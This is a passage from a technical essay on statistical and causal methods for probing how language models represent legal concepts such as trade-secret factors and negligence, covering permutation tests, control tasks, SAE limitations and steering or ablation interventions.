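The added ones count the true labelling as one more shuffle. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $m + 1$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genetics researchers often reported $b/m$ instead, which is too small. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, $b/m$ passes whenever $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. *Exact testing with random permutations*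 (2014) sets out the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact. When shuffles can repeat, as they usually can in practice, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

The mistake is worse when researchers run many tests. Testing 26 legal factors at each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers would take 936 tests. With 100 shuffles each, about nine would have $b/m = 0$ even if no layer contained relevant information, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. The corrected formula never gives a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so a test would need at least 18,719 shuffles to reach the strict threshold of $0.05/936$.

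The test also assumes that the observations are independent if there is no real effect. Passages from the same opinion are not independent, so all 20 passages from an opinion should get the same label in each shuffle. Shuffling the labels of all 980 passages separately would treat them as 980 independent cases, and the chance scores would vary too little.

Abdelwahab and colleagues ran a simpler test, randomising the labels in the training and validation sets and then testing the probes against the correct labels. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of all seven models. It fell just as far when they kept the labels and randomised the tokens fed to the model. They concluded that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. However, random labels for individual passages contain nothing that carries over to new passages, so a probe that had memorised its whole training set would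 also score 50%.

Their other check, which limited the size of the probe, is better evidence. They compressed the activations before training the probe for "ambition". At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the probe was 78% accurate when each activation was compressed to 40 numbers and 91% accurate with all 4,096. A probe with 40 weights has much less room to memorise thousands of examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

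Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the preposition tag, it counted as a preposition in every sentence.

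ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, but a probe could memorise them from the training sentences and apply them to the same words in new ones. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The results for the first layer of ELMo were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
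|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer made the probe only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on the random one. The larger probe's high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's almost identical score. But the linear probe could also memorise a good deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the usual way to restrain one, did not reliably help. Training on fewer sentences helped on parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags.

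Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit from easier access to the identity of each word. The probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on the second layer, but its selectivity was much lower (20.6).

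### Disagreement over control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need baselines but object to using the control task as one. The best possible probe for the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, although "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

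"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" recommends using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations carry. As a baseline, the paper replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which ignores context, and measures how much information is lost. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fixed word vectors reduced it to 0.39, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of the eleven languages.

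This baseline suits legal text, where a common worry is that the words alone give away the label. The advice to use the most accurate probe is harder to follow with 49 cases, because a flexible probe would need far more data to outperform a simple one. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show how easily a model's later layers could use the information, and call for a rigorous way to measure this.

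*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes evaluating a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels requires more bits than one that learns the task from a few examples.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to doubt selectivity. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, but the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was the least able to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and the baseline of Pimentel and colleagues led to mostly the same choice of probes in English, French and Spanish.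 Researchers still use selectivity, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

### A control task for reverse-engineerability

A legal control task needs something that recurs across passages, as words recur across sentences. For F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered), this could be the product. Researchers would assign each product a positive or negative label by coin toss and give that label to every passage about it. All the passages about pumps might be labeled positive, for example, whether or not the information in them could be reverse-engineered. The training and test sets would share products but not passages.

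If a probe scored 95% on F16 and 70% on the coin tosses, its selectivity would be 25 points. If it scored 94% on the coin tosses and most products in the dataset had mainly one label, it could have learned the F16 labels product by product. Including positive and negative passages about every product would rule that out. Testing only on new products would also rule it out, but the control task would then be useless because a new product's coin toss can't be predicted.

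With court opinions, a coin toss could instead assign a label to each judge, and all of that judge's opinions would get the same label. A high control score would show that the probe can recognise judges, which matters if some of them find for defendants much more often than others. The objection about lookup tables still applies, since a judge's name at the top of an opinion would make the control task trivial for almost any probe.

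### How uncertain is a small test?

Suppose a probe passes the permutation test with an AUC of 0.80 on 25 positive and 24 negative cases, none of which it was trained on. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wrote about medical scans, but their formula for the standard error of an AUC also works for probes. With $A$ for the AUC and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of positive and negative cases, it is

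$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ n_-}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that one positive scores above two random negatives. Here $Q_1 \approx 0.667$ and $Q_2 \approx 0.711$, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 24 \times 0.0267 + 23 \times 0.0711}{600}} \approx 0.064.$$

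The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.80, from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the probe might be mediocre or very good.

The 25 positives and 24 negatives make 600 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each case appears in 24 or 25 of them, so one unusual opinion can affect many pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.016, which is too small. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many cases.

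With an interval this wide, small differences between classifiers are also unreliable. If a word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.75 on the same cases, the probe's lead could easily be luck. Researchers can check by resampling the cases many times and recalculating both AUCs on each sample, which accounts for some cases being hard for both classifiers. With cross-validation, the 0.68 to 0.92 range is itself approximate, because the five probes share much of their training data.

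### Picking the best layer

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report only the best score. Suppose none of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers contains information about a concept, so that each AUC on the 49 cases varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.083. The usual 5% cut-off for a single layer would then be 0.64. If the layers' scores were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded this cut-off would be $1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 84\%$, and the best score would average about 0.68.

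Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the 36 layers behaved like six independent ones, the best score would average about 0.61. Trying several pooling methods and wrappers on the same cases would raise that average further. In the trade-secret study, there were only three layers to choose from, so this bias was probably small.

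Choosing a layer is still worthwhile. Gao and colleagues' tuned probe averaged 81.9% accuracy over all layers and 86.6% at the selected layer. They avoided the bias by dividing the examples into about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and choosing the layer on the validation set.

With 49 cases, a 16% validation set would have only eight, too few to choose sensibly among 36 layers. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the cases. Researchers hold out one of five groups, use cross-validation on the remaining 39 or 40 cases to choose the layer and ridge strength, and then test the probe on the held-out group. They repeat this for each group. If the rounds select different layers, the final score measures the selection procedure rather than any one layer. A researcher who wants to publish a single direction could instead fix the layer in advance, perhaps from results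 on another legal concept.

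## Is a legal concept one direction in the model?

A researcher who publishes one direction for a legal concept assumes that a single score can represent it. That is plausible for a fact pattern such as "no security measures", but less so for negligence, which requires several elements, or for reasonable care, where competent lawyers may disagree about the same facts.

### Adding up the elements of negligence

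A negligence claim normally has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused damage. If any element is missing, the defendant is not liable, however strong the others are.

Suppose a model has a direction for each of the four elements of negligence, and that an element scores 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Adding the four directions together gives a direction whose score is the number of elements present. If a doctor carelessly sends away a poisoned patient whom no treatment could have saved, there is a duty, a breach and damage, but no causation. The case scores 3 out of 4, although the doctor is not liable for the death.

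A cut-off can repair this, and a linear probe already has one in its constant $b$. With a cut-off of 3.5, only cases with all four elements count as negligence. But this depends on the element scores being close to all-or-nothing. Suppose an element scores between 1 and $1+s$ when it is present, depending on how strong the facts are, and between 0 and $t$ when it is absent. Cases with four elements then score at least 4, and cases with three score at most $3(1+s)+t$. A cut-off is sure to separate them only if

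$$3s + t < 1.$$

If $s = 0.2$ and $t = 0.3$, the left side is 0.9 and a cut-off just below 4 works. If $s = 0.4$, three strong elements can score 4.2, more than four weak ones, so outrageous conduct could make up for missing causation. With $n$ elements the condition becomes $(n-1)s + t < 1$, so longer legal tests leave less room for variation. A cut-off also doesn't help a researcher who wants the score to measure degree of liability, because the doctor's case would still score as three quarters negligent.

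As with F16, the model might instead store the conclusion along a separate direction. Researchers could test which kind of direction a probe has found by using cases that lack just one element. If they rescale the scores so that cases with no elements average 0 and cases with all four average 1, cases with three should average about 0.75 for a direction that adds up elements and about 0 for one that records the conclusion. Researchers can't distinguish the two using a test set that compares negligence cases only with unrelated passages.

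Several directions together may describe such a concept better than one. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, allows a concept to be a single direction, a flat subspace with several dimensions or a curved surface. The representation should be complete, containing all the information relevant to the concept, and exclusive, containing nothing else. The sum of the four elements is not complete, because it gives the same score to a case without causation and a case without a duty. A subspace with one dimension for each element would distinguish the two cases.

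### Breach under the Hand formula

Breach can also depend on quantities that multiply. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for breach. A defendant who fails to take a precaution breaches its duty if the burden of the precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

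$$B < P \times L.$$

Let the burden be 100. The third case below is exactly halfway between the other two.

| Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Breach? | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | No | 4.38 |
| 0.81 | 100 | 81 | No | 4.39 |
| 0.41 | 4,050 | 1,660.5 | Yes | 7.41 |

Any linear score for the halfway case is the average of the other two cases' scores. If both of those scores are below the cut-off, the halfway score is too, so no straight line on a graph of probability against loss can sort all three cases correctly.

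In logarithms, a straight line is enough. The formula becomes

$$\ln P + \ln L > \ln B,$$

and $\ln 100$ is about 4.61, which correctly separates the one breach from the two other cases. The point halfway between those two is also different on this scale. It has a probability of 0.09 and a loss of about 894, which multiply to about 80, so it is not a breach either.

This example illustrates how the form of a legal rule matters and is not a finding about models. A model might store probabilities and losses as they are, as logarithms, as rough categories or not at all. Researchers could test this by writing accident descriptions with stated probabilities and losses, then checking whether a ridge regression on the model's activations predicts the raw numbers or their logarithms better. They would need to vary both quantities widely, because if every loss were about 4,000, breach would depend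 only on whether the probability exceeded about 0.025, and a linear probe could predict breach without multiplying probability by loss.

### When a concept has a direction but a probe can't read it

A linear probe may be unable to detect a concept even if the concept has its own direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where an activation is a sum of concept vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear operation can recover the concepts from the activation. The distinction matters when a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions.

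Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model represents three concepts. A nondisclosure agreement adds $(1, 0)$, security measures add $(0, 1)$, and information that can be reverse-engineered adds $(2, 1)$.

| What the passage contains | Activation | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and security measures | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Reverse-engineerable information only | (2, 1) | No |
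| Agreement and reverse-engineerable information | (3, 1) | Yes |

The negative passage's activation is halfway between those of the two positives, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly. But if a passage contains at most two of the concepts, every combination produces a different activation, so a nonlinear method given the three vectors could identify which concepts are present.

The difference between linear and nonlinear recovery could matter at the scale of real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs activations of about 920 numbers and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, which by these estimates is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. The estimates are only a rough guide because they come from formulas with unknown constants,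 effectively set to one here.

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data by training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations. A sparse coding method, which searches for the best combination of learned vectors separately for each activation, reached 92%, and about 97% when they gave it the true vectors. With many more concepts, the sparse coding method could no longer learn good vectors and was less accurate than the probe.

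No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so it isn't clear how often this happens in language models. Legal factors would be a good way to study it, because real trade-secret cases may combine factors that never appeared together in the training data for Zhang and Ashley's probes.

### Probes for criminal verdicts

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, studies a model's provisional verdicts and also compares linear and nonlinear probes. It uses 92 synthetic criminal cases written by Claude Opus 4.5. In one, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's apartment. Anything over 28 grams creates a presumption that he meant to sell it, but he says he bought in bulk for his own use.

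DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned about each case before giving a verdict. After each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers inserted "VERDICT:" and measured how strongly the model favoured "innocent" over "guilty" as the next word. They then trained six types of probe on 16 cases to predict this leaning from the activations, and tested them on other cases. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the probe predicted the right side. The main results, for probes trained on the last 34% of each case's sentences, were:

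| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 95% |
| Small neural network on averaged activations | 81% |
| Linear, on averaged activations | 72% |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 50% |
| MultiMax | 33% |
| Linear, with an exponential moving average | 24% |

The success of the attention probe does not show that the leaning needs several directions. In the simple version that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give for their own experiments, the score is

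$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation for token $t$. The vector $v$ scores every token along a single direction, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. Suppose one token in 100 scores 10 and the rest score 0. Plain averaging gives 0.1, but an attention probe that puts half its weight on that token gives 5. The verdict leaning might therefore lie along one direction and be visible at only a few tokens.

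The small neural network's lead over the linear probe is more relevant, because both used plain averages. But a nine-point difference is weak evidence with only 16 training cases. The linear probe also reached 85% when trained on all the sentences, so the gap depends partly on the training data.

The 72% figure may be less impressive than it looks. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the worst probes had learned to predict the same side every time. If always predicting one side is 24% accurate, always predicting the other would be about 76% accurate, which is higher than the linear probe's accuracy in the table.

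The probes' target was the model's own leaning, not the correct verdict, and these ambiguous synthetic cases have no authoritative verdicts. A probe could be 95% accurate even if the model got the law completely wrong. This target still suits a study of the model itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they chose their labels for a similar reason, to study the model's internal "beliefs".

The probes do not seem to have found a general direction for judgement either, since they gave mixed to poor results on judgements outside criminal law. The researchers had five days for the project, at the end of a training programme, and used default settings for the probes, so better tuning might change the ranking.

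### What sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder might find separate features for the elements of a legal concept without labels for them. For negligence, a researcher could look for features for duty, breach and causation and then study how they combine. But the features do not always match the elements that lawyers use.

Feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one, is a common problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. A legal equivalent would be an SAE with features for passwords, locked rooms and staff training but none for security measures. Splitting could be one reason five features predicted F14 (restricted materials used) better than one did.

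Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates on them instead. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for female names that activates on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own feature.

F16 and F25 have the structure that makes absorption likely, because F25 (actual reverse engineering) implies F16 (possible reverse engineering). Suppose F16 adds the vector $w_1$ to an activation and F25 adds a further vector $w_2$. A passage with only F16 has the activation $w_1$, and one with both has $w_1 + w_2$. Two SAEs could reconstruct these activations perfectly:

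| Directions of the SAE's two features | Active features for F16 alone | Active features for F16 and F25 |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$ | 1 | 1 |

SAE training favours the second version because it uses fewer active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general result that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A lawyer who searched for F16 with the $w_1$ feature would then miss every passage in which the defendant had taken the product apart.

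The same survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in SAEs that have more features or allow fewer to be active. These rates are measured against directions from supervised probes, so any errors in the probes affect them. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

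SAE features have not consistently improved on plain probes either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks using Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For each task, they then chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the SAE probes. An SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 tasks, but including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

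The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful when data were poor, as they often are in law. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, uneven classes and randomly flipped labels. On average, the SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions.

Some earlier evidence for SAE probes may have depended on weak comparisons. Probes on the last token's SAE features beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods included attention probes. On eight text datasets with Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAE features averaged 94.6% accuracy and plain probes 95.6%.

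A single feature can also be narrow despite a high score. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. A feature for reasonable care with the same weakness would be of little use in a bilingual legal system such as Canada's.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose output directions stayed at random values. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single feature scored 0.721 in the trained version and 0.669 in the random one. With five features, the scores were 0.849 and 0.768. Training helped, but picking the best of thousands of random directions also did fairly well. This suggests a stricter baseline for the trade-secret factors, because Zhang and Ashley did not choose their random features by performance.

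Whether an SAE finds a feature also depends on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50. So if one SAE has no single feature for negligence, that is weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when researchers have already defined and labelled the concept. An SAE is more useful for exploring distinctions that nobody thought to label. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to wrongly labelled sentences in one of their datasets. They later found that logistic regression could also identify such errors, although the SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Lawyers could use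 both methods to find passages whose labels may be wrong.

### Standards on which lawyers disagree

Some legal standards, such as "reasonable care," are open-textured, meaning their wording does not settle how they apply to every new set of facts. A direction for such a standard may have no single set of correct labels to match.

Suppose two lawyers grade the same passages for reasonable care, and researchers use ridge regression to fit a direction to the average of their grades. If the ridge strength stays the same, the result equals the average of the directions fitted to each lawyer's grades separately, before any of the directions are normalised. For example, if one lawyer considers only how dangerous the conduct was and those grades give the direction $(1, 0)$, while the other considers only industry practice and those grades give $(0, 1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 45 degrees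 away from both.

The average also doesn't show whether the lawyers disagreed. A passage scores 0.5 if one lawyer gives it 1 and the other 0, or if both consider it borderline. Disagreement also limits a probe's accuracy. If the lawyers give opposite yes-or-no labels to 20% of the passages, no probe can average more than 90% accuracy across the two sets of labels, because it must contradict one lawyer on each of those passages.

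Differences between jurisdictions cause a similar problem. In Maryland, a pedestrian who was slightly at fault for an accident usually recovers nothing from a negligent driver, while a New York court would reduce the damages in proportion to the pedestrian's fault. If a passage gives the facts without naming the state, the activations are the same whichever law applies, so no probe, linear or not, can match both states' labels. A direction trained on Maryland judgments could at best represent liability under Maryland law.

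Using the model's own answers as labels does not avoid the problem, because they can change with the question's wording. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a negation or asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same judgement for all nine wordings.

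Some wordings contained double negatives, which people also find difficult. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a minority answer, the judgements were unanimous in only 33% of cases. For the base version of Llama-70B, the share of scenarios judged to be covered changed by 44 percentage points when the statement was changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered". If researchers used those answers as training labels, this change would flip at least 60 of the 138 labels. They could easily get two different directions for "covered by the insurance" from the same model and scenarios.

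The models were not a reliable substitute for human labels either. Each scenario came with about 30 human judgements, which GPT-4 matched best when given the plain yes-or-no question. Even with a cut-off based on the human data, its probabilities predicted the majority view only 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and her policy covers water from an "internal source". Only 17% of the human judgements favoured coverage, but GPT-4 gave it a high probability.

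The researchers chose models with little training beyond pretraining and instruction-following, and all of them are now old, so newer systems may be more consistent. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which examines judgements about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts, is more optimistic. It argues that language models, when used properly, improve on current methods enough to justify careful use in legal practice.

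A direction for an open-textured standard needs a description of whose judgement it represents, such as "what most lay readers consider covered" or "what this model answers to this question". Researchers could fit separate directions for different lawyers, jurisdictions or question wordings and test each one on the others' labels. If the directions transferred well, a single direction might be a reasonable summary; otherwise, it would be better to publish them separately.

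## How interventions test whether a model uses a direction, and where they mislead

A direction can predict several lawyers' labels even if it doesn't affect the model's answers. Intervening can test whether it does, but using a vector fitted to one concept often changes other things too, so the answer may change because of those rather than the concept.

### Measuring the answer

Suppose a model has read a trade-secret case and must say whether the defendant is liable. Just before answering, it gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A convenient outcome measure is the difference

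$$m = z_{\text{liable}} - z_{\text{not liable}},$$

where $z$ is the logit of each answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, show that when each answer has its own token, this difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If $m = 2$, "liable" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "not liable", or 88% against 12% if there are no other answers.

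"Not liable" is more than one token, so it is easier to ask the model for the letter A or B. A should mean "liable" in half of the prompts and "not liable" in the other half, so that any preference for one letter cancels out in the average.

Some changes are also easier to see in logits than in probabilities. Adding 1 to $m$ raises a 50% probability of "liable" to 73%, but raises a 98% probability only to 99.3%.

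The law determines which way $m$ should move. F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered) favours the defendant, so strengthening it should lower $m$. Strengthening F16 should have little effect on questions it has no bearing on, such as whether the plaintiff sued in time.

### Removing a direction

The simplest ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto the unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

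Every passage then scores zero along $v$. If the model's normal scores are far from zero, setting every score to their average is safer, because an unusual value can disrupt the model by itself.

After one direction is removed, a second probe may still find the concept along others, so amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) repeats the removal. The researchers train a probe, project out its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until the probes do no better than guessing. They examine the model's output only after the last round. Each round removes another dimension, along with any other information along it, so they compare the effect on the output with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

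LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. Let $\delta$ be the difference of means for a yes-or-no concept, $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the activations. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how far the activation lies along the covariance-corrected direction, and the subtraction moves it along the difference of means. Afterwards, both classes have the same average activation, and no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every passage the same probability. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept.

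### Adding or swapping information

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation vectors, which varies enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore set $\alpha$ to a fixed fraction of each activation's length.

Patching takes its values from another run. It can replace a whole activation, or only the score along one direction:

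$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

For example, the source could be a passage in which the plaintiff locked the room, and the run being changed could use a passage in which the landlord locked it.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports an experiment that patched attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The clean prompts listed pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and ended with a word such as "clean" for the model to pair with its opposite. The corrupted prompts broke the pattern by pairing "cold" with an unrelated word like "house". For each head, the researchers inserted its average activation from clean runs into a corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer, "dirty", rose.

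A direction is necessary for an answer if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if changing it is enough to change the answer. The tests support different claims:

| Test | What it changes | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Gives every passage the same score along $v$ | The answer needed something along $v$ |
| Repeated erasure or LEACE | Removes whatever lets a linear probe predict the concept | The answer needed something that predicts the concept |
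| Steering | Adds a chosen amount along $v$ | A shift along $v$ is sufficient to change the answer |
| Patching | Inserts a score from another passage | The difference between the two passages along $v$ is sufficient to change the answer |

Researchers can also use patching to test necessity by inserting values from a corrupted run into a clean one and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

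### Controls

A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so the first control is to repeat the test with pushes of the same size in random directions. These should affect $m$ much less than a push along the concept direction does. With SAE features, the equivalent control is to delete random features that are about as active as the one under study.

Unrelated prompts test for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker compared the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences before and after steering, $p_0$ and $p_T$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

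$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_t p_0(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(t \mid x)}{p_T(t \mid x)}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of neutral sentences and $t$ ranges over the possible next tokens. $K$ is zero if steering has no effect on these predictions. If a sentence had two equally likely continuations and steering made them 60% and 40%, its contribution would be about 0.02. The researchers then chose the steering strength for each direction so that $K$ was the same for all directions. Otherwise, one direction could seem better at steering simply because it disturbed the model more.

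Testing several strengths, including negative ones, shows whether $m$ changes steadily with the concept. An effect that appears only at an extreme strength may come from activations unlike any the model produces on its own.

Steering near the end of the model carries a further risk. At the last layer, if we ignore a rescaling step, each token's logit is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector $u$ for that token. Steering therefore changes $m$ by

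$$\alpha\,(u_{\text{liable}} - u_{\text{not liable}}) \cdot v.$$

A direction pointing along the difference between these two vectors would change the verdict far more than a random direction would, but only by making one word more likely than another. Swapping the letters A and B also helps here, because a direction that merely favours A raises $m$ in half of the prompts and lowers it in the other half.

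### A surface cue that passes the tests

A direction can pass all these controls and still be the wrong one. Suppose each activation is $(c, s)$, where $c$ is $+1$ if a legal fact is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and $s$ is defined the same way for a familiar phrase. Half of the passages have the fact, and $c = s$ in 90% of passages. The model's output is $m = 2s$, so it depends only on the phrase.

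Among passages with the fact, $s$ averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and among the others it averages $-0.8$. The difference of means for $c$ is therefore

$$\delta = (1, 0.8) - (-1, -0.8) = (2, 1.6).$$

Adding $\delta$ to an activation raises $s$ by 1.6 and $m$ by 3.2, which makes the odds of "liable" about 25 times higher. Projecting $\delta$ out of $(1, 1)$ gives

$$(1, 1) - \frac{3.6}{6.56}\,(2, 1.6) \approx (-0.10,\ 0.12),$$

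and $m$ falls from 2 to about 0.24. The steering test suggests that the legal fact is sufficient to change the answer, and the ablation suggests that it is necessary. Both are wrong.

Testing random directions would not reveal the error. If the activation had 4,096 numbers and $m$ still depended only on $s$, a random vector as long as $\delta$ would typically change $m$ by about 0.08, a fortieth of the effect of $\delta$. Varying the strength would not reveal it either, since $m$ rises linearly with strength. Unrelated prompts would look normal as long as the phrase had no influence on them.

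Erasure misleads in the same way. The first probe can predict $c$ perfectly from the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate has no effect on $m$. But $s$ still predicts $c$ 90% of the time, so a second round removes $s$ too. LEACE removes $c$ and the part of $s$ that $c$ predicts, which leaves $(0,\ s - 0.8c)$.

The researcher can solve this problem by fitting the direction to minimal pairs that change the fact but keep the phrase the same. Their difference is $(2, 0)$, and adding it or projecting it out does not change $m$.

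| Intervention on a passage with the fact and the phrase | Activation afterwards | Outcome $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Add the difference of means | (3, 2.6) | 5.2 |
| Project out the difference of means | (−0.10, 0.12) | 0.24 |
| Repeated erasure, first round | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Repeated erasure, second round | (0, 0) | 0 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| Add the minimal-pair direction | (3, 1) | 2 |
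| Project out the minimal-pair direction | (0, 1) | 2 |

The model's ordinary answers would have been enough to raise suspicion. When the fact is present without the phrase, the activation is $(1, -1)$ and $m$ is $-2$, so the model gets the case wrong. Researchers should therefore check the model's answers on passages that contain only the fact or only the phrase before they intervene.

A real model may have many such cues, and the researcher will not know all of them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the difference between two representations as a mixture of several concepts whose directions may overlap. This mixture varies between examples, which the paper gives as a reason the effects of steering are hard to predict.

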